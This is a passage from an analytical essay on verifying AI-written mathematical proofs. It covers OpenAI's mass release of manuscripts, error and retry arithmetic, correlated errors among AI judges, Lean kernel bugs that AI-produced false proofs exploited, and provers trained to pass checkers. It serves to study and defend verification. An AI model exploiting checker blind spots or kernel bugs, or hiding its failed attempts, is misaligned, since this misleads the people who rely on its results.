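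The model tried roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems tried.

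Most results came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. At least two of the most prominent results did not follow this procedure. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and the other is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

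Reports disagree about how many of the results have formal proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42 percent, presumably leaving out three that OpenAI had withdrawn. Leech and colleagues also give 42 percent, but apparently of the 372 problems, which would be about 156. DeMillo and Lipton counted 162 and compared that number with all 722 manuscripts. These figures are consistent if DeMillo and Lipton were counting families of manuscripts, since families average just under two manuscripts each and 156 of them would contain about 300. On that reading, 419 manuscripts lack a Lean check, and the 560 implied by DeMillo and Lipton's comparison is too high. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about 50 percent lacked full verification.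 That estimate may be rounded or may count other kinds of checking.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation among the changes, so some of the 14 may have had only minor faults. Others probably had serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites The Conversation as saying that some of the corrected papers had flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

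Accounts also differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts, while Fakti relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Both could be true if the experts were working for OpenAI, or if an outsider's message prompted the audit. If OpenAI's version is right, the company might have caught the error by finishing the audit before publication.

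OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. In an article dated 29 November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, though it relied mainly on reports from October. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts don't give an error rate, because nobody has reported reading most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly worried about the results that haven't been checked in Lean.

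OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel based at the Institute for Advanced Study. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI helped assemble the group after more than two dozen Fields medallists published an open letter criticising the industry's rush to solve problems. On 29 September the group published recommendations urging companies to be more open about how they obtain their results, including which model they used.

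Another of the group's recommendations conflicts with the release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the group warned of a two-tier system in which laboratories with private models get ahead of everyone else. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, says the group's first statement opened by advising laboratories not to test advanced problems on internal models. The association opposes the whole enterprise, but following this advice would also help checkers. If a public model had written the manuscripts, outsiders could run it again and count its failures. The group has not endorsed the October results.

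### More than a century of volunteer reading

If each of the 722 manuscripts took 40 hours to check, checking them all would take 28,880 hours. A volunteer who gives 5 hours a week, or 260 a year, would need about 111 years.

Forty hours per manuscript is an assumption, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported spending less, eight to ten hours, on an average referee report. At nine hours each, the total falls to about 6,500 hours, or 25 years, but a reader working at that speed would skip many steps. Checking only the 419 manuscripts without a Lean check, at 40 hours each, would take about 64 years. By comparison, three hours of computing for each of the 372 families takes about 1,100 hours in total, and a company can run many problems at once.

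In principle, 111 volunteers could do the work in a year, but each would need to know the right field. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. According to Infobae, he told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal proof. Even finding the relevant manuscripts takes effort. OpenAI published about 40 pages of summaries as a guide, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through them overwhelming.

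Writing quality is a poor guide to which manuscripts to skip. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than he was used to. In an article reprinted in Information Age as *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. That would be reasonable if the journal could send the paper back to a human author, but the proof might still be correct.

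### What to read first

Somebody who wants to use one of these theorems can save time by looking at what its proof depends on. The zeta function result is a good candidate for early checking. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and the new paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the Lean check. A number theorist who only needs the theorem can therefore read those nine lines and the definitions behind them. Nobody has made the same comparison for most of the other formal statements.

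Another manuscript claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The paper is only 62 pages long, but it relies on two other new results from the same release that no outside expert has confirmed. If each of the three results has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The three withdrawn papers failed in this way because of one sign error. If reviewers first read the manuscripts that others cite, they would catch such an error before anyone spent time on the papers built on it.

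A random sample would help readers judge how far to trust the unchecked manuscripts. If a team picked 60 of the manuscripts without a Lean check at random and found no errors, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of them are wrong, assuming it misses no wrong proofs. If it misses one wrong proof in five, the limit rises to about 6 percent. At 40 hours per manuscript, the sample would take 2,400 hours, which is about nine years for one volunteer but a few months for a paid team. Since errors spread within a family, the team should pick families first and then one manuscript from each.

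### How the share of wrong submissions changes the result

As the earlier example of 1,000 papers showed, a referee's results depend on how many of the submissions are wrong. For a referee who passes every correct proof, let w be the share of submissions that are wrong and ε the false acceptance rate. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is then

εw / (1 − w + εw).

The referee in that example catches 80 percent of wrong proofs, so ε = 0.2. The table shows what gets through, and how many wrong proofs the referee would have to catch to keep false results to 1 percent of those accepted.

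| Submissions that are wrong | Accepted proofs that are wrong, if the referee catches 80% | Catch rate needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 5% | 96% |
| 50% | 17% | 99% |
| 68% | 30% | 99.5% |

The last row is realistic for at least one AI system. Google DeepMind's 2026 study of the Erdős problems began with 700 that Bloom's website listed as open. An automated check narrowed the system's answers to 212 candidate solutions, and human experts graded 200 of them. They judged 137, or 68.5 percent, fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were mathematically correct, so a referee who checked only the logic would have accepted them all. But only 13 answered the question in the sense Erdős intended, and some of those 13 repeated solutions already in the literature. Most of the other 50 relied on a loose wording that made the problem easy.

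That system dates from late 2025, and newer ones are probably more accurate on problems of the same difficulty. First Proof, the project behind the ten-problem test that Tao describes, gives a rough idea of their accuracy. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first batch and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026). A machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, reports that experts thought at least five were likely to be correct and had changed their minds about one that first seemed right. Up to half of the answers may therefore have been wrong.

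In the second batch, which Tao describes, at least one of four systems gave a passing answer to seven of the ten problems. If each system answered every problem once, between 7 and 28 of the 40 answers passed, so 30 to 82.5 percent failed. The graders also marked exposition, so some failed answers may have been badly written rather than wrong. Even 30 percent is far above the 5 percent in the first row of the table, but these were individual answers, and a laboratory that screens its results before publishing them should do better.

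### Repeated attempts and missing failures

So far each wrong proof has had one chance to get past the checker. A prover can also keep writing new proofs of the same statement until the checker accepts one. If the checker's errors are independent and every attempt is wrong, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If a checker accepts 2 percent of wrong proofs and attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 18 percent after 10 wrong attempts and 64 percent after 50. To keep that chance at 2 percent over 50 attempts, the checker could accept only about 0.04 percent of wrong proofs. The chance grows more slowly if the checker tends to give similar proofs the same verdict, and faster if training has made the prover more likely to produce errors the checker misses.

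Human authors can also raise the chance that a flawed proof is accepted by sending a rejected paper to another journal, but each attempt takes them months. An AI system can make 50 attempts in an afternoon, and a company may publish only the last one. Readers then see a single proof that passed a check with a 2 percent false acceptance rate, without seeing the 49 attempts before it.

Failed attempts matter just as much when they are spread over many problems. Suppose a laboratory tries 4,000 problems and can solve 300 of them. Its checker accepts all 300 correct proofs and 2 percent of wrong ones. If the laboratory makes one attempt at each of the other 3,700 problems, the checker accepts 74 wrong proofs, so about 20 percent of the 374 accepted proofs are wrong. If it makes ten attempts at each, the checker accepts a wrong proof for about 677 of those problems, and 69 percent of the problems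 it reports as solved have wrong proofs. Someone who sees only the accepted proofs can't tell whether the laboratory made one attempt or ten.

Laboratories have usually left out these numbers. Tao complains that they announce successes but often omit failures, the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) reported ten results, each with a Lean proof, and gave about $2,000 as the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions. Willison (2026) remarked in a blog post that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

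The October release was more informative, because OpenAI gave the total of about 4,000. But OpenAI didn't identify the problems the model had failed to solve, and Sutherland thinks it should. Only ten families came with a summary of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues say the same ten came with prompts, although IBTimes Australia cites Scientific American as saying that OpenAI published none. For the other families, readers can't tell how many drafts the model wrote or how OpenAI chose among them. The average of three hours suggests that the model didn't write thousands of drafts.

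Even the total of 4,000 may be hard to interpret. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model could have dropped questions it couldn't answer before they were counted as problems.

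### A hundred papers a day

Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, argues that a low error rate would not solve the problem. He imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the wrong one and might miss it anyway. He would gladly use a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs, as long as he could read the formal statements well enough to know that they matched what he meant.

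Checking a day's output of 100 papers at 40 hours each would take 4,000 hours, or 500 people working an eight-hour day. If 1 percent of the proofs were wrong and referees caught 80 percent of those, finding each error would take 5,000 hours of reading, compared with about 74 hours if 68 percent were wrong. Referees therefore find fewer errors per hour as the prover improves, and those who almost never find any are likely to become less careful.

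Kontorovich considers the objection that a system whose papers are correct 99 percent of the time is already more reliable than the published literature. It probably is, if Bergman's reviews are at all typical, since about one paper in eight of those reviewed had a false result. Kontorovich answers that readers can judge a human paper's reliability from its exposition and its handling of awkward cases, whereas 100 papers from one system all look alike. This is a persuasive reason to think readers couldn't pick out the wrong paper in a single day's batch, but they could still learn over time that the system is less reliable in some fields than in others.

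His stronger claim, that any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable, goes too far. If someone's work depends on 50 papers that are each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40 percent. At 99.999 percent, the chance falls to 0.05 percent, which most mathematicians would accept. But it is hard to confirm that the error rate is so low. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one paper in 100,000 is wrong, someone would have to check about 300,000 papers and find no errors.

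### What the remedies cost

Formal proof is the most effective way to reduce how much people have to read. If OpenAI had published only results with a Lean check, readers in October would have faced 300 manuscripts instead of 722, and could have concentrated on the statements in each. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggested a milder option, which was to announce the verified manuscripts first. This would have had little drawback for OpenAI except a delay.

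Requiring formal proofs from all authors would be much more burdensome, because formalising by hand is slow and a hobbyist may not be able to afford enough computing to automate it. The rule would also be harder to meet in some fields than others. Kontorovich wrote in September 2025 that he couldn't even state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean, because the libraries lacked the definitions. AI systems have since made formalisation much easier, but the rule would still favour large laboratories and subjects that Mathlib covers well.

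A formal proof may also not match the paper that comes with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants the theorem, but anyone who takes a lemma from the paper is relying on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

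Limits on submissions are easier to introduce. A journal could let each sponsor submit, say, two AI-written papers a year, which would give sponsors a reason to send only their best. This would restore some of the old filter by making each submission valuable again. But a limit also delays correct results, penalises a laboratory that really has hundreds of them, and is easy to evade by finding more sponsors. A journal also can't stop a company from posting whatever it likes in its own repository.

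A company can limit how many results it announces, though. On 26 October OpenAI announced three results instead of hundreds, and arranged for outside specialists to coordinate the checking of two of them. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that two of the three specialists coordinating the checking of this proof helped develop the hypothesis in 1999. At the specialists' request, OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately.

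The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Withholding the proof saves others from reading something that may be wrong, but it also prevents other experts from finding a mistake. The specialists checking the exponential time result asked in an open letter what rules should govern early access and conflicts of interest.

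Automatic filters take even less effort. Tao imagines journals using AI tools to flag papers with inadequate verification, missing citations or incoherent writing, as they now use software to detect plagiarism. He would keep human referees for the papers that pass. The referees would probably still have a lot to do, since most of the answers that experts graded in the Erdős study were wrong even after an automated check.

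Filters can also reject good work. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the October release, its output described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That warning could be right or wrong, and an editor who trusted it would never find out which. Authors with unusual methods or poor English are the most likely to be turned away unfairly, while a fluent AI-written proof may pass easily. If authors can query a filter as often as they like, they get the repeated attempts in the retry formula, so journals would have to limit the number of tries or keep the filter private.

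Almost anyone could meet a requirement to disclose every attempt. Hobbyists can save their chat logs, and laboratories already have the records. A useful disclosure would list the problems tried, the number of attempts at each, the check that selected the published proofs and how many drafts that check rejected. Readers could then estimate how many papers are likely to be wrong and decide how closely to check them, though they would have just as many to read. The main drawback is for companies, which would have to reveal what their models can't do. Outsiders would also have to trust a company's numbers as long as its model is private. If the model were publicly available, they could repeat some of the attempts.

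## Choosing checkers that do not fail together

People who want a proof checked usually want several independent checkers, but "independent" can mean two things. Two checkers have independent errors if knowing that one missed a mistake doesn't help predict whether the other did. A checker has independent interests if they gain nothing from either verdict. A panel can have one kind of independence without the other. Two strangers with no stake in a theorem may skip the same step because they learned the subject from the same textbook. An employee of the laboratory that produced a proof may find an error that everyone outside it missed.

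Human refereeing makes the checker partly independent of the author. A journal's editor picks the referee, so the author can't simply choose a friend, and most referees have little to gain or lose from a paper's publication. In a small field, though, the only competent referee may be a collaborator, a competitor or someone whose own papers use the theorem. Auditors have a clearer conflict of interest because the companies they check pay them, which is one reason the law gives them duties of their own.

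It is harder to make checkers' errors independent, because most second opinions come from later readers, who often share the referee's training and habits. The seminar groups that studied Voevodsky's paper all missed the same faulty lemma. If five groups each missed such an error one time in five, and their misses were unrelated, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Groups that read in the same way would all miss it much more often.

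### How often both checkers miss

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of wrong proofs, and a journal accepts a proof only if both pass it. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same proofs. The share of wrong proofs that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

The first term, m², is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. In the table, m is 20 percent and, as in the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 submissions are wrong. The table also assumes that the checkers pass every correct proof.

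| Checkers | Wrong proofs that pass | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 100 of 600 (17%) |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 4% | 20 of 520 (4%) |
| Two, ρ = 0.6 | 13.6% | 68 of 568 (12%) |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 20% | 100 of 600 (17%) |

When two checkers have equal miss rates, shared errors remove a fraction ρ of the second checker's benefit. At ρ = 0.6, the second checker provides only 40 percent of the benefit it would if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. In the last row, the checkers are copies, so the second adds nothing. Two runs of one AI model can differ by chance, so their correlation may be somewhat below 1.

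### What AI models get wrong together

The best measurements of shared error among AI models come from tasks other than checking research proofs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, the average pair matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if models chose at random among the three wrong answers. On the 349-model leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

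Choosing the second model from another company helps only a little. On the 71-model leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. In the same regression, accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

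The 60 percent can't be used as ρ in the formula, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models missed, whereas ρ depends on how often two models miss the same ones. A proof is either right or wrong, so two checkers that both reach the wrong verdict always agree.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ itself. They showed AI judges pairs of answers and counted an error whenever a judge preferred the one that a trusted label marked as worse. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs the average correlation was 0.21. For n judges with average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

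n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. This number describes how much information the votes contain, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The joint miss formula gives nearly the same ratio. Two judges that each err on 8 percent of pairs would both err on 0.6 percent if their errors were unrelated, and on 4.8 percent with a correlation of 0.56. By the other formula, the three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

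Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, even flawless judges would appear to err together on those pairs. Among judges with an apparent error rate of 8 percent, this alone could produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10 percent of them at random, and the average correlation barely changed. But they report that test for the ten weaker judges, who were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels could have little effect.

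Weaker checkers can still be useful because they make different mistakes. The correlation ρ between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. If two checkers miss wrong proofs at rates a and b, they both miss the same wrong proof at a rate of ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). A strong checker that misses 8 percent of wrong proofs, paired with a weak one that misses 34 percent, would let through about 3.6 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for two strong ones. But the weak checker might also reject a third of the correct proofs, so it is better used to raise objections for someone else to review than to veto a proof.

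A checker can also be too lenient toward a prover similar to itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent.

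Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect may be weaker for proofs, because the checker sees an argument as well as an answer. But a step that looks obvious to the prover is likely to look obvious to a similar checker.

Voting doesn't remove errors that checkers share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 percent of the time, but it was often outvoted because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. Votes on a multiple-choice question don't show which dissenter to believe, but a checker who objects to a proof can name the step that fails, and a person can then examine it.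 Every specific objection is therefore worth following up, even if fourteen other checkers passed the proof.

### One false proof, two kernels

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the versions' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as unrelated errors would produce. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others,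 so programmers working separately still make mistakes in the same places.

Proof assistants face the same risk. Lean has an official kernel, and Chris Bailey wrote a separate one, called nanoda, in a different programming language. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he produced with AI assistance. Both the official kernel and an approximately week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

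Nanoda and Lean's official kernel both accepted the false proof because they had unrelated bugs, according to an explanation from Lean's developers that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The proof exploited a bug in the official kernel that nanoda did not have, and a different bug in an older version of nanoda. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the official kernel's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. DeMillo and Lipton are therefore wrong to attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". The blog post they cite, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, opens by remarking that nanoda "somehow" missed the error too, but that remark does not explain why.

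Adding a second kernel protects against honest mistakes much better than against an adversarial prover. Suppose each of two kernels has a gap that an honest mistake has one chance in 10,000 of slipping through. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance of slipping through both is one in 100 million. An adversarial prover can search for each gap separately. If it needs 10,000 attempts to find a gap in each kernel and can use both gaps in the same proof, it needs 20,000 attempts in all. The second kernel makes an honest mistake 10,000 times less likely to be accepted but only doubles the adversarial prover's work. Only a worst-case guarantee of soundness would rule out a successful search.

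Public bug reports can make kernel bugs faster to find. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official kernel, suggested instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. Either way, someone who relies on two kernels has to keep both up to date, because an old version may have a publicly documented bug.

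DeMillo and Lipton's worry is justified in other cases. A third Lean checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's July bug because its developers had carried over that part of the code. In August, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that could make Lean accept a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. According to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026, nanoda also accepted the false proof built on one of these bugs. Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have that bug. Nanoda rejected the false proofs built on another, and it was immune to the third because it doesn't run on the same underlying software as the official kernel. So running both nanoda and lean4lean alongside the official kernel would probably have caught more bugs than adding either one alone.

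Lean's developers had the July fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug. In the notes for the new version (Lean, 2026), they also urged users to update nanoda. They promised to invest in more testing and in further independent kernels. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to the kernel and related code, some of which fixed other soundness bugs, while others only added precautions. The developers added more precautions when they fixed the three bugs OpenAI found. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, those bugs required a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people checking proofs from a source they don't trust. Those people probably include anyone who receives a proof from an AI system trained to satisfy Lean.

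### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI helped Lean's users by reporting those bugs, but it has a conflict of interest because it also wants Lean to accept its proofs. The conflict was easier to see when OpenAI chose the people who would judge its Yang–Mills claim.

The company said its models had written a proof in prose by 9 September 2026 and finished the Lean version on 16 October. By the time it announced the result ten days later, it had given the 1,147 pages to the five physicists. David Gross led the committee. Its members included Arthur Jaffe, who with Edward Witten had written the official description of the prize problem.

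Very few people can judge a proof like this, so there was a reasonable case for not sending other experts one that might be wrong. The committee later said it hadn't expected or asked for the claim, and felt responsible for checking the work before distributing it. It compared its role to that of moderators who screen papers for a preprint server. OpenAI also named the members before they reached a verdict, so it couldn't quietly replace them if they found a mistake.

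The comparison with moderators is weak, because OpenAI had already announced the result. A commenter on one critical blog post likened this to moderators publishing a paper's title and abstract but withholding the paper. Readers heard that OpenAI had solved half of a famous problem, but they had no way to check. Advisers a company helps choose don't always side with it. OpenAI had helped to assemble the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which still called for immediate release.

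When a producer picks its own referees, it can privately consult several panels and name only one that approves. If five panels each have a 10 percent chance of passing a wrong proof and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one approves it is about 41 percent by the retry formula. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and naming the committee early made it harder. But a company that already knows which experts are likely to be impressed doesn't need to consult several panels. Peter Woit, who teaches in Columbia University's mathematics department and often criticises hype in physics, also objected to the committee's expertise, writing in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that Jaffe was its only expert on the rigorous construction of such theories.

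The committee said it was satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They published the code but withheld the prose proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". They judged that OpenAI's model had proved the first half of the prize problem, that the theory exists as a mathematical object. The proof doesn't address the second half, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten called the result a "very important milestone".

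Woit disputes that the first half is done. The official description excludes a weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory, and in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he argues that OpenAI proved exactly this weak form. He doesn't claim to have found a false step. If he is right, this is a statement mismatch, which extra kernels can't detect. Jaffe helped write the description, so he presumably knew about the exclusion, which is some reason to trust the committee. Woit isn't a neutral reader either, but anyone with the right training can compare the formal statement with the official description.

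About a month after the announcement, the committee gave in to the criticism and released all 1,147 pages, along with its assessments. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says the assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the prose claims. OpenAI had also claimed to have constructed the theory of the strong nuclear force and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit calls the committee's reports on these two constructions highly incomplete, and he disputes the description "unified completion" because the construction leaves out the Higgs field. His account is hostile, and his objections don't show that any of the proofs is wrong.

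The delay did little to prevent confusion. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. The committee could have done the same checking with the manuscript already public, as the specialists on the exponential time hypothesis did.

### Putting a panel together

Checkers for an AI-written proof should differ in the tasks they perform as well as in the models they use, because different software doing the same task may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, at marking against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. A second decision model, from a different vendor, also shared errors with them on most of the tests.

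Checkers should do different tasks, so that one can catch errors another misses. One checker can read the argument step by step. Another, without seeing the argument, can look for a counterexample or try to prove the theorem by a different route. If there is a formal proof, the panel can check it with current versions of several kernels, preferably including one whose developers didn't reuse the official code. A person who knows the subject should compare the formal statement with the claim and test the definitions on awkward cases. That person may notice that the formal theorem is weaker than the claim, even if they can't follow a million lines of Lean.

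The panel should then measure its shared misses on errors that someone has planted. Suppose an organiser inserts one mistake into each of 200 correct proofs and mixes them with proofs left unchanged. Two checkers each miss 40 of the 200, and 25 of those are the same proofs. Unrelated errors would give an overlap of about eight. The joint miss rate is 25/200, or 12.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 percent. Rearranging the joint miss formula gives

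ρ = (0.125 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The unchanged proofs show how often each checker rejects correct work. Planting errors also avoids a doubtful answer key, because the organiser knows where each mistake is. Lean's developers already test kernels this way. Their *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, for example, is a small false proof that a correct kernel must reject.

Planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, so the organiser should include errors from earlier proofs by the same system, such as the sign error in OpenAI's October release. The organiser should also look at which mistakes the checkers share. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. If three of five checkers always miss errors in limiting arguments, the organiser should replace one of them,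 whatever the average correlation is.

Someone other than the producer should choose the checkers. A journal editor could do it, or a mathematical society could draw names from a list of qualified people it compiled before the proof arrived. The producer can pay for the checking and point out conflicts of interest, but it shouldn't nominate checkers or decide which reports to publish. In a field with only a few experts, the best choice may be a rival. Levent Alpoge and Ethan Sussman were already working on their own Yang–Mills construction when OpenAI announced its proof, and had posted a manuscript of about a thousand pages on the three-dimensional case. They had reason to hope OpenAI's proof contained a mistake, so their word alone that it was wrong would have carried little weight. But if they had identified a faulty step, other experts could have checked it.

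## Testing the check against a prover that tries to pass

Planting mistakes in proofs measures how often a panel misses errors that nobody chose for being hard to catch. A prover trained to satisfy a checker makes a different mix of errors, and the checker may accept far more of them than its record on planted mistakes suggests.

### What referees take for granted about authors

Referees assume that the author wants the proof to be right and has already looked for mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that all publishing depends on the author checking the work before a reviewer does. The two researchers set groups of coding agents to work on optimisation theory and several areas of physical science, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and formal proofs than they could review in months. They have found no major scientific error in the part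 they have checked, but no human has done a first check of the rest. A fresh agent did review every result, but this also means that the surviving results are the ones an AI reviewer passed.

A referee's shortcuts also depend on good faith. Tao calls the signs of struggle in a human-written proof "natural friction". He distinguishes them from artificial friction, such as typos and clumsy phrasing, and worries that AI polish removes both. If a 40-page proof has one doubtful lemma and the writing shows where it is, a referee with ten hours can spend five of them on that lemma, but if every page looks equally smooth, the referee has no reason to favor any of them and spends 15 minutes on each.

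Asking AI systems to include the signs of hesitation found in human proofs would not help much. A human author's hesitation is informative because it comes from real difficulty, but a model trained to please referees could learn to write hesitant remarks anywhere.

### How a 5 percent miss rate can grow

Suppose a referee reads 10,000 wrong proofs by honest authors and accepts 500 of them, a false acceptance rate of 5 percent. Those 500 contain the kinds of mistake this referee overlooks, which honest authors make by accident in about one wrong proof in 20. A prover selected for getting its proofs accepted will concentrate on those mistakes. If it submits only wrong proofs that contain them, the false acceptance rate rises to 100 percent, even though the referee is as careful as before.

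Training can produce this shift gradually. Suppose a model works on problems it can't solve, so all its proofs are wrong. The checker accepts 5 percent of them at first, and it always gives the same verdict on the same proof. The odds that a proof is accepted therefore start at 1 to 19. If each round of training doubles those odds, the checker's false acceptance rate rises as follows.

| Rounds of training | Odds of an accepted proof | False acceptance rate |
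|---|---|---|
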